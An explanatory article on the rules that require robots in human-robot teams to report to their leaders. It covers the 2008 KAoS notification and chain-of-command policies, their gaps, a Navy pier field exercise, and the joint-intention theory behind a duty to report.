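# Notification obligations in human-robot teams: what robots must report to their leaders, and why

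## Human-robot teams and the knowledge they must share

A notification obligation is a rule that requires a robot to report a certain kind of event to a certain recipient, whether or not anyone asks. Such rules are part of the design of human-robot teams, in which people and partly autonomous machines divide a job such as searching a damaged building or guarding a pier. The people often cannot see what the machines are doing. In 2008 researchers at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition published a short set of these rules, under which a robot must tell its team leader when a higher authority gives it a request, when it starts an action on its own initiative, and when that action ends, whether it succeeds or fails. Much of the reasoning behind the rules comes from earlier studies of how people coordinate with each other and with cockpit automation.

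Suppose a robot is helping someone fix a sink. The person, lying under the basin, sends it to the garage for a wrench, and the robot finds the garage door locked. If it sends no message, the person assumes for the first minute or two that it is on its way, and after five minutes may think it is having trouble finding the wrench. These are sensible guesses, but they are wrong once the robot has stopped at the door. Nothing has happened in the kitchen to correct them, and the person has no particular reason to ask.

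### Joint activity

*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) sets two conditions for any joint activity: the parties intend to work together, and what each of them does depends on what the others do. Two musicians who play the same piece in different rooms are not playing a duet, and two researchers who each write half a paper and then join the halves have worked in parallel. Fetching a wrench for the person under the sink meets both conditions, even though the robot does it alone. The person cannot tighten the fitting until the wrench arrives, and the robot is in the garage only to help fix the sink.

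Dependence comes in degrees, and *Toward an Ontology of Regulation* (Feltovich, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2007) sorts joint activities by what ties the parties together. Two groups that want the same conference room on the same day depend on each other only for the room. Opposing football teams depend on each other's every move but want opposite results. Players on the same side depend on each other's moves and want the same result. So do the person and the robot at the sink, if a robot can want anything (a question that comes up again below).

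Klein and colleagues studied conversation, relay races, highway traffic and high school football coaching, and concluded that coordination in all of them has the same three requirements. The first is interpredictability, which means that each party can predict with reasonable accuracy what the others will do, how long it will take them and how hard they will find it. Each party must also act predictably, since erratic behavior spoils everyone else's predictions. The second is common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share and know they share. The third is directability, each party's ability to change what the others are doing when conditions change. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, pair directability with observability. People have to be able to see what an automated system is doing and will do next, or they will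 not know when to step in.

The locked door damages all of these at once. The person's estimate of when the wrench will arrive is wrong, and the supposedly shared picture of the job is out of date. Directability also fails, though less obviously. The robot would accept a new instruction, such as to get the key from under the flowerpot, but nobody knows there is a reason to give one.

### How a message becomes common ground

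Common ground is the most important of the requirements, because predictions about a partner mostly depend on it. Klein and colleagues follow the psychologist Herbert Clark in dividing it into what the parties bring with them, the public events of the activity so far, and the current state of the activity. The person and the robot start with a floor plan, some vocabulary and perhaps a convention that tools live in the garage. As the activity proceeds, they also come to share the knowledge that the person has asked for a wrench and that the robot has left the kitchen. With enough common ground, people can be very brief. A relay runner can shout "stick" without explaining that the baton is coming and that the next runner should put a hand out. Feltovich and colleagues caution that common ground is not necessarily good, since what the parties share may suit the job badly.

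Clark and Brennan (1991) argue in *Grounding in Communication* that saying something is not enough to make it shared knowledge, and they draw their evidence from ordinary conversation. In one recorded exchange, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies, "have a car?" He says yeah, and only then does she answer no. After his first sentence, the man had uttered a question but had not yet managed to ask her one, because she had not taken it in.

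A contribution has two phases. In the presentation phase, A puts a message to B. In the acceptance phase, B gives A evidence of having understood it. Until that evidence arrives, B might not have noticed the message, might have noticed it without hearing it properly, might have heard it correctly without grasping what A meant, or might have understood it. Clark and Brennan call the whole process grounding, and it ends when both parties mutually believe that B has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. The evidence they need depends on that purpose. A nod is enough for gossip, but callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number the operator gave them word for word more than 70% of the time.

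The absence of a complaint is weak evidence of understanding, so people generally look for positive evidence. This can be an acknowledgement such as "uh huh", continued attention, or a relevant next move, as when B answers the question. Relevant next moves keep the theory from implying an infinite regress, in which every "uh huh" would need its own "uh huh" in return, because a sensible answer both shows understanding and carries the conversation forward.

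Klein and colleagues borrow from Clark the idea of a ladder with four rungs. On the lowest, a person merely notices that a message has come. On the second they make out the words, on the third they grasp what the sender meant, and on the top rung they respond. If someone has reached one rung, it is fairly safe to infer that they have also reached the rungs below. For example, if the person under the sink shouts back where the key is, they must have heard and understood the message about the door. Inferring a higher rung from a lower one is risky, because a phone can receive the robot's message without anybody reading it.

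Klein and colleagues regard one pattern as the typical failure when people assume what others know without checking. One party assumes that another knows something. The other doesn't know it, and doesn't know that there is anything to know, so asks no questions, and the first party takes the lack of questions as confirmation. A version of this happened to a crew in a flight simulator after researchers introduced a fuel leak in one wing. The captain suspected a faulty gauge. A real leak would make the plane handle badly, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, "Are you having any trouble?" The first officer said no. He was struggling to keep the plane level, but he was managing it, and he assumed the others already knew about the leak. The crew took another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel.

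This case bears directly on whether a robot should report without being asked. The captain did ask, and he got an honest answer, but he asked the wrong question because he did not know what the first officer had noticed. People who need information are usually in this position, so a team that relies only on questions depends on its members guessing what to ask about.

Compulsory reports may not solve the problem, and Klein and colleagues doubt that people should have to report back on every message. In one of their cases, a speaker asked an associate to send a colleague "the presentation" from an earlier talk, and the associate sent the slides without the exercise handouts. A duty to confirm might have exposed the gap, but Klein and colleagues think the associate would have spelled out what had been sent only if already unsure about the handouts. They think it would have been better for the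 speaker to explain what the materials were for. A fixed rule has an advantage over the associate's discretion because it applies even when the sender feels sure, but whoever writes the rule still has to foresee which details will matter.

There is also some doubt about how far a theory of conversation applies to teamwork. *Reconsidering Common Ground*, which analyzes a recording of abdominal surgery done with an endoscopic camera, describes difficulties in applying Clark's model to what the people in the room did. Klein and colleagues warn that conversation is a poor guide to following a plan or taking direction from a leader, both of which robot teams do often. The case for notification, though, relies only on the fairly modest claim that a fact sent in a message is not shared until there is evidence that the recipient understood it.

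### Situation awareness

Engineers who design control rooms and cockpits more often speak of situation awareness, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divides into three levels: perception (noticing the relevant facts), comprehension (understanding what they mean for the task) and projection (anticipating what follows). A person can have one level without the next. Someone may notice that the robot has been gone for ten minutes without realising that it is stuck, or may realise that it is stuck without working out that the water will still be off at dinner time. Teammates share situation awareness to the extent that their understanding of the situation matches where their work requires it to.

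Team members can have shared situation awareness without common ground, although people do confuse the two. Their awareness is shared if they understand the situation in the same way, but common ground also requires them to know that they do.

Klein and colleagues describe a military exercise that shows the gap. The command post had a large display intended to give everyone a common picture of the battlefield. The brigade commander heard about a critical event on his radio and saw it appear on the display. He could not tell whether one of his staff had seen it, so he spent time doing an aide's job, making a radio call to point it out. If the staff member had already noticed and understood the event, the two had shared situation awareness before the call but still lacked common ground, because the commander could not count on what his subordinate knew. By showing everyone the same facts, the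 display had removed the exchange in which one person tells another something and sees that it has been understood.

Not everyone on a team needs to know everything. Kruijff (2012), in *How Could We Model Cohesiveness in Team Social Fabric in Human-Robot Teams*, argues from work with fire brigades that awareness in a rescue team is spread across roles, and that what each member needs to know depends on their assignment and the people it connects them to. For example, the operator of a ground robot needs to know about the debris in front of the tracks, while the mission commander needs to know that the corridor is blocked. This is one reason reporting rules specify a recipient as well as an event.

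### Why robots make this harder

Human teams often lose common ground, and repair it by glancing at each other, overhearing things and noticing that somebody looks puzzled. Human-robot teams can do much less of this, partly because robots tend to work where nobody can see them. Clark and Brennan list eight properties that a medium may offer, among them a shared place, mutual visibility and the ability to send and receive at the same moment. Face-to-face talk has six of the eight. Email has two: the reader can reread a message, and the writer can revise it before sending. A robot that texts from the garage is in roughly the same position as someone writing an email, because it gets no nod and its message may go unread.

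Kruijff describes joint rescue exercises in 2011 in which the safety directors standing near the robots understood the robots' surroundings best, but the protocol barred the directors from describing what they saw. The crew in the remote control post had to work out the situation from the robots' cameras and from what other team members said over the radio. Much of the radio traffic was people telling each other what they had found and where they meant to look next.

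A robot also has little evidence of what its human partners already know. Klein and colleagues wrote in 2004 that few software agents or robots were meant to really understand their operators' signals. Machines have since become much better at language, but part of the difficulty is unrelated to intelligence. A robot in the garage cannot tell whether the person in the kitchen has heard the door handle rattle. A human helper in the garage would not know either but would probably shout just in case, whereas a robot shouts only if someone has designed it to.

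In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) described airline cockpit automation as "strong but sometimes silent and difficult to direct when time is short". It was strong because it had the authority to act by itself, and silent because it gave little sign of what it was doing. Pilots asked questions such as "What is it doing now?" and "Why did it do this?" Woods, Sarter and Billings had earlier called the result an automation surprise. The risk is greatest when the system acts without having just been instructed to, when the crew's understanding of how it works has gaps, and when feedback about its present and future behaviour is weak. Crews seldom learned from the displays that the automation was not doing what they expected. They usually found out when the aircraft did something unexpected, such as fly through the altitude where it should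 have levelled off, and by then they might have little time to recover.

Klein and colleagues recount a simulator study in which pilots had programmed altitude limits for an approach when a late change of runway came in. Entering the new runway made the software delete the limits, and the only sign was that two indications vanished from the display. Of 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed or understood what had happened. The other 14 eventually noticed, but only two of them recovered before the aircraft broke the limits. A human copilot would almost certainly have kept the limits in mind, or at least mentioned dropping them.

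Evidence from robots in the field supports this too, but is more limited. In December 2011 seven people took turns operating a ground robot from a remote post in a staged tunnel accident at an Italian fire service training area. The robot could navigate by itself and speak to its operator about what it observed, whether an action was possible and when it was starting one. Kruijff concluded from field experience of this kind that people become less willing to accept a robot's autonomous behaviour when it does not make clear what it is doing and why, which can damage common ground and then trust. These were initial observations, made before most of the data had been analysed, and the link between lower acceptance and lost common ground rests more on argument than on measurement.

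Calling people and robots partners or a team assumes that a machine can be a team member, and not everybody agrees. William Clancey, who later wrote about human-machine joint activity with Feltovich and colleagues, argued that "assistant" is the better word because real collaboration requires a being with a personal project, and a machine has only a task. Kruijff distinguishes by autonomy, so a fully remote-controlled robot is a tool, while a partly autonomous one may be a teammate. Klein and colleagues concede much of Clancey's point. They accept that no machine of their time could fully enter into the tacit agreement that holds human teams together, which includes a duty to tell the others before dropping out. They keep the word "team" mainly because it helps designers focus on the right problems. The choice of word makes little difference in the locked-door example, because a tool that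 stops working out of sight leaves its user with the same false belief as a silent teammate would.

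## The rules: who must be told what, and when

The Florida researchers' rule for the locked garage door is that a robot must notify the requestor when a requested action finishes. The requestor is whoever asked for the action, here the person under the sink. An action has finished when the robot has completed it, aborted it or failed at it. When the door blocks the robot, its navigation task fails, so the robot sends a message to the person in the kitchen.

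That rule may be enough for one person and one robot. A larger team has a leader, and often a commander above the leader, so the person who requests an action may not be the one relying on the robot. For such teams, the researchers published thirteen rules in four sets: acknowledgement, progress appraisal, chain of command and notification. Five rules require a robot to send a message, four each waive one of those requirements in a stated case, and the other four determine whose requests a robot may act on.

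The researchers called these rules policies, meaning machine-enforceable rules that sit outside the robot's own program, and wrote them in a software framework named KAoS. All thirteen policies apply to robots, and none gives a human team leader any duties, so whether that leader reports to the commander depends on training and custom.

### What a robot owes the requestor

The acknowledgement and progress appraisal sets belong to the role of teammate. A role here is a bundle of permissions and duties that a robot takes on with an assignment and drops when it leaves. A sentry, for example, must stay at its post, announce any breach of its boundary and report the breach to its immediate superior. A teammate's duties are more general. Three of the rules concern acknowledgement:

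1. A robot must send the requestor an acknowledgement when it accepts an action.
2. It need not acknowledge a teleoperation request, in which a person drives it by remote control.
3. It need not acknowledge a query.

The progress appraisal set has the same shape:

1. A robot must notify the requestor when a requested action finishes, whether the robot completed it, aborted it or failed.
2. It need not notify the requestor that it has completed a teleoperated action.
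3. It need not notify the requestor that it has completed a query.

An acknowledgement lets a busy person turn to something else, knowing that the robot has taken the job, but it doesn't show when the work will begin. None of the thirteen rules requires a robot to report that it has started a requested action, so a robot can accept a request, spend twenty minutes on an earlier task and still comply with all of them.

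The other set of rules, called "progress appraisal", is narrower than its name suggests. The term normally means judging how far an activity has come and whether it will succeed in time, but these rules apply only when the activity ends. A robot that is halfway along a pier and running late does not have to notify anyone. The researchers expected the requestor to draw conclusions from the absence of a message, or to ask the robot for its position and make a new estimate.

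### What the requestor can already see

The four waivers are based on an idea the researchers called direct observability. It applies when the person who made a request can see that the robot received it, understood it and is acting on it. If someone tells a robot to move forward five metres and it starts rolling, announcing that it has received the request and begun to move adds nothing. Similarly, a robot asked "where are you" can answer that it is in the library without first acknowledging the question. Clark and Brennan made the same point about conversation between people.

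The two sets waive slightly different things. A robot under remote control never has to acknowledge a command or report that it has carried one out, but it must still report that it has aborted a command or failed. Suppose an operator tells a robot to move five metres and it stops after three. The operator may well see it stop, but can't tell from that whether a wheel has jammed or the robot has measured the distance wrongly and registered the move as complete. If a wheel has jammed, the robot must report the failure, but if it has measured wrongly, it sends no message because it has recorded a success.

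The same rule applies to queries. A robot that has lost its GPS signal may be unable to answer a question about its position, and if it doesn't reply, whoever asked can't tell whether the question arrived. Only completed queries are exempt, so the robot has to report that it could not answer.

The rules use the type of command as a stand-in for what the requestor can see, sometimes a poor one. Someone steering a robot from a distant control room gets no acknowledgement, even if the video has frozen. A robot that accepts a search task from a person standing beside it must acknowledge the request, even if it sets off at once in full view. The same researchers elsewhere described the exception to acknowledgement as covering any directly observable action. That version fits the exception's purpose better but would be harder to automate, because the robot would have to estimate what the requestor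 can see.

### Whose requests a robot may act on

The chain-of-command set consists of permissions and one prohibition:

1. A robot may perform actions that its team leader requests.
2. It may accept actions that a higher authority requests.
3. It may not perform actions at the request of just anyone.
4. It may accept self-initiated actions, which it starts without a request.

A higher authority is anyone above the team leader in the chain of command. The ban on work from outside the chain of command is meant to prevent confusion and conflict among team members, for example when somebody from another team tries to borrow a robot that is already busy. Self-initiated actions are allowed as an exception, since a strict ban might also stop a robot from acting on its own initiative.

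A robot can legitimately receive work from its team leader, a higher authority or its own program. The leader automatically knows only about the work they assigned. Unless told about the rest, the leader may make plans that depend on a robot that is no longer free.

### The three notification rules

The notification set exists to keep the leader informed about work that the leader did not ask for:

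1. A robot must notify its team leader when a higher authority requests an action from it.
2. A robot must notify its team leader when it starts a self-initiated action.
3. A robot must notify its team leader when a self-initiated action finishes, whether the robot completed it, aborted it or failed.

A robot must tell its leader about a request only if the request comes from a higher authority. The leader does not need notice of their own requests. The robot must refuse requests from outside the chain of command, but no rule requires it to report the refusal to its leader.

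The table combines the notification rules with the duties to the requestor. It leaves out the waivers for queries and teleoperation.

| Source of the action | When the robot accepts it | When it starts | When it finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team leader | Acknowledgement to the team leader | No message | Report to the team leader |
| Higher authority | Acknowledgement to the higher authority; notice of the request to the team leader | No message | Report to the higher authority |
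| The robot itself | No message | Notice to the team leader | Report to the team leader |

The table simplifies the timing of this notice. A robot must notify its leader when the higher authority makes the request, which may be before the robot accepts it. The leader can therefore learn of a request without learning whether the robot accepted it, because the robot sends its acknowledgement to the higher authority.

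"Team leader" in these rules is a role, so if somebody else takes over the team, the reports go to the new leader without any change to the rules. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Policy Management across Multiple Platforms and Application Domains*, describe a similar policy of notifying the supply clerk when someone uses the last item, which requires the system to look up who the clerk currently is. They also say that a whole team typically hears about a problem but that some notifications are best sent to the leader alone, though they don't explain which ones or why. Volume is a plausible reason, since five robots broadcasting every start and finish would produce many messages that most of the team could not use.

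### What each notification adds

Suppose a commander sends one of a lieutenant's two robots to look behind a shed. If the robot had duties only to the requestor, it would acknowledge the order and later report the result to the commander, while the lieutenant went on planning a search for two robots with only one available. The lieutenant would receive an abort report if the robot had dropped one of his tasks to go to the shed, but he would receive nothing if it had been idle. Robots must therefore also notify their leader when a higher authority makes a request of them.

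People in the armed forces also receive conflicting orders. Article 1024 of the US Navy's regulations, which appears in the training text *1021. Authority Over Subordinates*, applies when an enlisted person receives an order that annuls, suspends or modifies an earlier one from a different superior. The sailor must immediately tell the second superior about the conflict. If that superior insists, the sailor must obey the new order and report this to the first superior as soon as practicable.

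The robot rule is broader than the Navy's because it covers any request from above, including one that conflicts with nothing. But a sailor must first tell the officer who gave the new order about the conflict, so the officer can withdraw the order before it is carried out. A robot has no duty to warn a higher authority that it is already busy, so a commander could unknowingly pull it off an urgent job. Its team leader, once notified, can call the commander and object, though by then the robot may have left.

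When a robot acts on its own initiative, there is no separate requestor, so the acknowledgement and progress rules don't require it to inform anyone. Unless the leader happened to be watching, they would learn of the action from its consequences. Woods and Sarter counted this among the situations in which cockpit automation was most likely to surprise its crew. With a notice at the start, the leader at least knows that the robot is busy and has a chance to stop it.

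The chain-of-command set already permits self-initiated actions, and the robot must notify its leader when it starts one, so the leader can interrupt the action but cannot approve it first. The researchers could have required the robot to ask permission, which Johnson and colleagues list among the duties a policy can impose, and the group had already made robots beep before they moved. A permission rule would suit work in which a wrong move has serious consequences, but a robot outside radio range would have to stand still until somebody could answer.

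At the end of an action it started on its own, a robot reports to its leader so that the leader knows whether it is free again or stuck. If a robot gets stuck between two pallets while investigating a noise, the leader needs to know that it has stopped investigating and will not return by itself. The progress appraisal rules would not require this report because they apply only to requested actions.

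### Gaps in the wording

The most serious gap is that no rule requires a robot to tell its leader when it finishes a task for a higher authority. The lieutenant hears about the task when the commander asks for one of his robots. When the robot finishes, it has to report only to the commander, who is the requestor, so the lieutenant may not learn whether it is available again or has broken down. Oddly, a leader receives a fuller account of what a robot does on its own initiative than of what it does for the leader's superior. The commander may pass the news on, but compulsory reports are supposed to make the team less dependent on somebody remembering to do that.

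This was probably an oversight. In a looser summary of their policies, the researchers included a duty to notify the team leader of a change in status, which could cover the case. A rule that a robot must notify its team leader when it finishes an action for a higher authority would settle the matter. The researchers described the notification and chain-of-command sets as a starting point and a test bed.

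A pause causes a similar difficulty. If a robot suspends the lieutenant's search to serve the commander and will resume it afterwards, the search has not been completed or aborted, nor has it failed. The lieutenant receives a notice of the commander's request and has to infer that his own task is on hold. The Navy's article explicitly covers this case by requiring a sailor to report an order that suspends another.

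In other places, the literal wording produces too many messages. The waivers for queries and teleoperation lift duties to the requestor, but no similar waiver limits the notices to the team leader. Because the rules treat a query as a kind of action, if the commander asks one of the lieutenant's robots where it is, the robot must answer the commander and also notify the lieutenant that a higher authority has made a request. If the commander takes over the robot by remote control and tells it to turn left 45 degrees and then move forward five metres, the robot must notify the lieutenant of each command. The lieutenant would want to know about the takeover, but one message would be enough.

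It is also unclear which actions count as self-initiated. A robot that steers around a crate during a search is presumably still carrying out the search, and its leader would not want a report of every swerve. Moves ordered by the network software are harder to classify. Johnson and colleagues describe a system that, when a robot drives out of radio range, obliges another available robot to move and act as a relay, though no person asked for that move. Unless the move counts as self-initiated, the second robot's leader loses the use of the robot without being told, which the notification set is meant to prevent.

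The rules specify an event and a recipient but not the content of the message. A robot could satisfy them by reporting only "Task failed", although a person deciding whether to send a second robot to the garage would want to know about the locked door. The rules also do not require the leader to confirm that a notice has arrived. In Clark and Brennan's terms, they require the robot to present the information but do not ensure its acceptance.

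### A later version of the rules

*Implementing Collective Obligations in Human-Agent Teams using KAoS Policies* (van Diggelen, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2009) describes a different set of reporting rules, based on duties that belong to a team as a whole. Its example is the duty to keep the crew of a Mars mission safe. When a team member notices an event that triggers the shared duty, such as a failing spacesuit, it must notify the team leader, who then becomes responsible for dealing with it. If the team has no leader, a member that can handle the problem takes over as leader, while a member that cannot must notify the whole team. Members who learn of the event from a teammate do not repeat the notification.

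These rules also assign completion reports differently. A team member must normally notify the requestor after performing a requested action. But if it knows who has the next job in the plan, it must notify that teammate instead, and a higher-priority exception lifts its duty to the requestor. This makes sense if the report is meant to tell the next teammate to begin, but less so if the requestor wants to follow the whole plan. Van Diggelen and colleagues accept that someone who wants to monitor progress may need further rules.

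A simulation applied the rules to a team of five astronauts and two rovers, all of them simple programs. In the most centralised version, an astronaut called Brenda sees Benny's spacesuit fail and notifies Herman, the leader. Herman asks a rover to bring Benny to the habitat. When the rover reports that it has finished, Herman asks Albert to perform surgery, and when Albert reports that he has finished, Herman asks Anne to nurse Benny.

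With the greatest autonomy, the same emergency produces different messages. Brenda tells six teammates the news one after another, including Benny, who presumably already knows. Anne takes over as leader and gives the team the whole plan at once, and the rover and Albert each notify the team after doing their part. The published sequence of events ends with Herman nursing Benny and includes no final report to Anne, although she made the plan.

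The 2009 rules are weaker than the 2008 ones in that they require a report only after a team member has performed an action. Van Diggelen and colleagues left failure reports to future work. If the rover broke down on the way to the habitat, no rule would require it to tell Herman, who would be left waiting for a message. The 2009 rules also leave open the gap over borrowed robots, since the completion report still goes to the requestor or to whoever acts next.

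### The exercise on the Navy pier

The researchers tried out the 2008 rules at Bravo Pier, a working military pier at the US Naval Air Station in Pensacola, Florida. A team of two people and five robots had to find and apprehend an intruder hiding among buoys, pallets, barriers and small structures. The researchers chose more robots than one person could easily handle, and included a second person because this raises its own coordination problems.

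One of the two people, the Commander, worked remotely using speech and a map display, and could not see the pier directly. The other, the Lieutenant, worked alongside the robots and usually had them in sight. He carried a laptop in his backpack and wore a head-mounted display. Four of the robots were Pioneer 3AT vehicles with sonar, GPS, and different combinations of cameras and laser scanners. The fifth was the tBot, a reconfigurable robot that the institute had built.

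The Commander began by asking which resources were available and who had a laser. He then formed two subteams by speaking to the system. Team Alpha had two robots, one of which he made the leader. Team Bravo had two more robots under the Lieutenant, and the tBot stayed outside both. The acknowledgement rule was useful here because a robot looks the same after joining a team, so without a message the Commander would have had no sign that the assignment had worked.

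The pier had a fence along one side and water along the other, which left the intruder two ways out. The Commander marked the area on his display and told each subteam to secure one side. Alpha's robot leader used a spatial reasoning service to work out where to go and gave orders to its teammate. On the other subteam, the marked area appeared on the Lieutenant's map.

The Commander then asked to be told when each team was in position. The software immediately turned this into a new policy, and Alpha's robot leader reported when it got there. The four sets contain no such obligation, and it would be hard to write one in advance because being in position mattered only to this plan. The ordinary report of a finished action might not have worked, since securing one side of a pier has no obvious end. The researchers had built a similar policy for tracking, where one partner needs to know, before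 moving away, that the other can see the target. People ask for this by saying something like "let me know when you see the target".

With both sides secure, the Commander ordered a search. Alpha searched under its robot leader, while the Lieutenant directed Bravo in ordinary language, using either exact commands such as "turn left 45 degrees" or looser ones such as "speed up". The researchers' two accounts differ on who found the intruder and who was told. In one, a robot found the intruder and the appropriate team leader received a report. In the other, either a robot or a human found the intruder and the rest of the team received the news. It is therefore unclear whether this was a report to a leader or a general announcement.

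The intruder was hiding in narrow passages full of obstacles, which suited the tBot. The Lieutenant tried to send it in, but it was not on his team, so the chain-of-command rules blocked the order and the system notified him that he was not authorized to give it. None of the thirteen rules required that explanation, but without it he might have mistaken the refusal for a fault. He asked the Commander, who assigned the tBot to his team with a spoken order. This gave the Lieutenant authority over the robot without anyone having to change its own program. An operator guided the tBot through the obstacles by voice and then by joystick, and it apprehended the intruder.

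All four sets of rules were in force during the exercise, but the researchers describe only some of the rules taking effect. The acknowledgement rule applied when the Commander formed the subteams, and the chain-of-command rules applied when the Lieutenant tried to use the tBot. The discovery of the intruder may have triggered a progress report, depending on which account is right. The researchers do not describe any of the three notification rules taking effect. The Commander gave his search orders to the subteam leaders rather than directly to individual robots, and the researchers do not mention a robot starting anything unasked.

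The exercise showed that real robots could work outdoors under such rules and that a commander could add a new reporting duty by speaking. Johnson and colleagues also argue that handing routine coordination to software lets people concentrate on critical tasks and avoid serious errors. The exercise provides little evidence for this, because the researchers reported no comparison with a team working without the rules and did not measure what the Commander or the Lieutenant knew about the robots during the search.

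## Why commitment to a shared goal creates a duty to report

The Florida researchers based their rules partly on *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991), which analyzes what it takes for several agents to do something together. An agent here is anything that acts on beliefs and goals, such as a person, a program or, loosely speaking, a robot. *Teamwork* builds on *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990), whose main result is that agents who commit to a shared goal also commit to telling each other when to stop pursuing it. That duty follows from the commitment, so it doesn't have to be added as a separate rule. If this result carries over to robots, some of the 2008 rules only spell out what joining a team already involves. The result supports the reports that a robot owes to a requestor much better than it supports the three notification rules.

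### Two cars and no commitment

Suppose one driver, A, is leading another, B, until B recognises the way home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. Levesque and colleagues argue that this is still not a convoy. A may realise that he has forgotten where B lives. He can't rationally keep a goal he believes is impossible, so he gives it up, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding away and leaving B puzzled. Or B may recognise a street and pull over to enjoy the scenery, without considering how A will interpret it.

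Considerate drivers have trouble too. If A makes an odd turn, B may wrongly conclude that A is lost and make other plans. If B stops with engine trouble, A may wrongly conclude that B knows the way and drive on. B may even hesitate to stop a failing car because he worries about how A will interpret it. These problems can arise even if neither driver drops out, as long as each thinks the other might do so without a signal.

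### What the commitment consists of

Levesque and colleagues begin with one agent. An agent x has a persistent goal p if x believes that p is not yet true, wants it to become true, and will go on wanting this until x believes that p is true, that p can never be true, or that the reason for wanting it has gone. They write the reason as q:

```
(PGOAL x p q) =
    (BEL x ¬p) ∧ (GOAL x ◇p) ∧
    (UNTIL ((BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p) ∨ (BEL x ¬q))
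           (GOAL x ◇p))
```

BEL stands for belief, ◇p means that p is true now or later, and □¬p means that p is false from now on. In an UNTIL expression, the second part stays true until the first becomes true.

The definition of commitment for a single agent can't be extended to a team by treating the team as one big agent and replacing belief with mutual belief, because team members find things out separately. Two agents mutually believe something if both believe it, each believes that the other believes it, and so on indefinitely. (This is stricter than common ground, which requires only understanding "well enough for the purpose".) If x alone learns that the goal p is impossible, x has to drop it, yet the extended definition has both agents keep the goal until they mutually believe that it is impossible. Letting everyone drop the goal as soon as the mutual belief lapses doesn't work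 either, since any doubt about a teammate would then dissolve the team.

The solution was to weaken what teammates may assume about each other. They cannot assume that a partner is still pursuing p, because the partner may have just discovered that there is no point. They can assume that the partner is either pursuing p or trying to share such a discovery. The 1990 paper called this state a weak goal, and later papers call it a weak achievement goal. Smith and Cohen (1996), in *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language*, give it four cases:

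```
(WAG x y p q) =
    (¬(BEL x p) ∧ (GOAL x ◇p)) ∨
    ((BEL x p) ∧ (GOAL x ◇(MB x y p))) ∨
    ((BEL x □¬p) ∧ (GOAL x ◇(MB x y □¬p))) ∨
    ((BEL x ¬q) ∧ (GOAL x ◇(MB x y ¬q)))
```

MB stands for mutual belief. The top line describes an agent that is still working on p. The other lines describe an agent that believes p is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, and wants its partner to share that belief.

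A joint persistent goal combines these parts. The agents mutually believe that p is not yet true and that both of them want it (MG, for mutual goal). They also go on mutually believing that each has a weak achievement goal (WMG) until they mutually believe that p is true, impossible or irrelevant:

```
(JPG x y p q) =
    (MB x y ¬p) ∧ (MG x y p) ∧
    (UNTIL ((MB x y p) ∨ (MB x y □¬p) ∨ (MB x y ¬q))
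           (WMG x y p))
```

### Two robots and a gas cylinder

In this example, two robots are searching a smoke-filled warehouse for a gas cylinder, G on the ground floor and U on the upper floor. Their joint persistent goal, p, is that one of them locates the cylinder in the building, and the reason, q, is that the fire crew needs to know where it is before going in. On the loading dock, G reads a collection note showing that a haulier took the cylinder away yesterday. G's duty to tell U follows in five steps.

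1. G now believes that p will never be true. U doesn't, so they have no mutual belief about it.
2. An agent's goals must be consistent with its beliefs, so G stops having the goal of locating the cylinder. Strictly speaking, the joint persistent goal ends here too, because one of the parties has given it up.
3. The UNTIL clause is still in force, however, because only a mutual belief can end it. G must therefore still have a weak achievement goal.
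4. G is no longer pursuing p, does not believe that anyone has found the cylinder, and has no reason to think that the crew has lost interest. The only case left is the one in which G wants itself and U to mutually believe that the search is hopeless.
5. G keeps this new goal until it succeeds, provided it doesn't change its mind about the note. So G is now as committed to informing U as it was to finding the cylinder.

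If G finds the cylinder behind a forklift, the same reasoning commits it to making the success a mutual belief. Otherwise U would keep searching upstairs.

Irrelevance works slightly differently because the goal can still be pursued. Suppose the crew tells G that it has decided not to enter the building. The search is now pointless but still possible, so G could satisfy the definition by continuing. If G stops, it must aim to tell U why. The 1990 definition of a weak goal lacks the case for irrelevance. Read literally, it would require G to keep searching until both robots mutually believed that the reason for the search had gone. The version with four cases lets G stop and makes it responsible for telling U.

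A radio message is the usual way to reach mutual belief, but not the only one. If both robots were on the loading dock reading the note, and each knew the other was reading it, G would not need to send anything. The same logic applies to the 2008 rules, which waive notification for actions the requestor can already see.

U benefits because it can keep working when it loses track of G, knowing that G will try to tell it if the work becomes futile. Levesque and colleagues compare the alternative to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent protects itself by quitting at the first suspicion and the project collapses. Cohen and Levesque describe the overhead of teamwork as what agents accept in exchange for sharing a load in a way that survives some failures and misunderstandings.

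The proof also assumes that the agents can always eventually reach the correct mutual belief, which a bad radio link may prevent. Levesque and colleagues suggest using q as an escape clause, for example by including an expiry date.

### Which robot rules follow

Smith and Cohen show that a request followed by a confirmation creates a joint persistent goal. The requester commits first, by making it known that they want the action done and will treat the other party as a teammate. The robot makes the matching commitment when it confirms, so the acknowledgement required by the 2008 rules is the step at which it joins the team for that task. The requester can commit first because they can expect either a confirmation or a refusal, and a refusal releases them. The 2008 rules require a message only when the robot accepts, so a robot that silently declines a request leaves the requester waiting.

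The duty to report completion follows closely from the theory, because a robot that believes it has done what someone asked must aim to make this a mutual belief. Levesque and colleagues point out that contracts work the same way, since a contractor must be ready to show the client that the work is done. This is why contracts usually have concrete deliverables, and why a contract merely to think about something would be strange.

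Smith and Cohen's theory requires a reply to the robot's claim that it has finished, while the 2008 robot rule does not. Under the theory, the joint commitment is discharged only once the requester replies that they believe the claim. If the requester disagrees, the task stays open.

Reports of failure fit the theory fairly well, though the rule requires them sooner. Under the theory, the duty begins when the robot believes that the action will never succeed, but a "failed" status may mean only that one attempt did not work. Somebody might unlock the garage door in ten minutes, for example, and the robot could then succeed. The person under the sink would presumably still want to know now, so the rule seems to suit the purpose here better than the theory does.

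Aborted actions are harder to explain. If a robot aborts a task because it has found it to be impossible or pointless, the duty to report follows as before. But if the robot changes its mind, Smith and Cohen concede that this cannot be classified as a violation under their model. It only implies that there was never a joint persistent goal, which is an odd result for the person who was relying on the robot. The 2008 rule, however, covers every aborted request, whatever the robot's reason.

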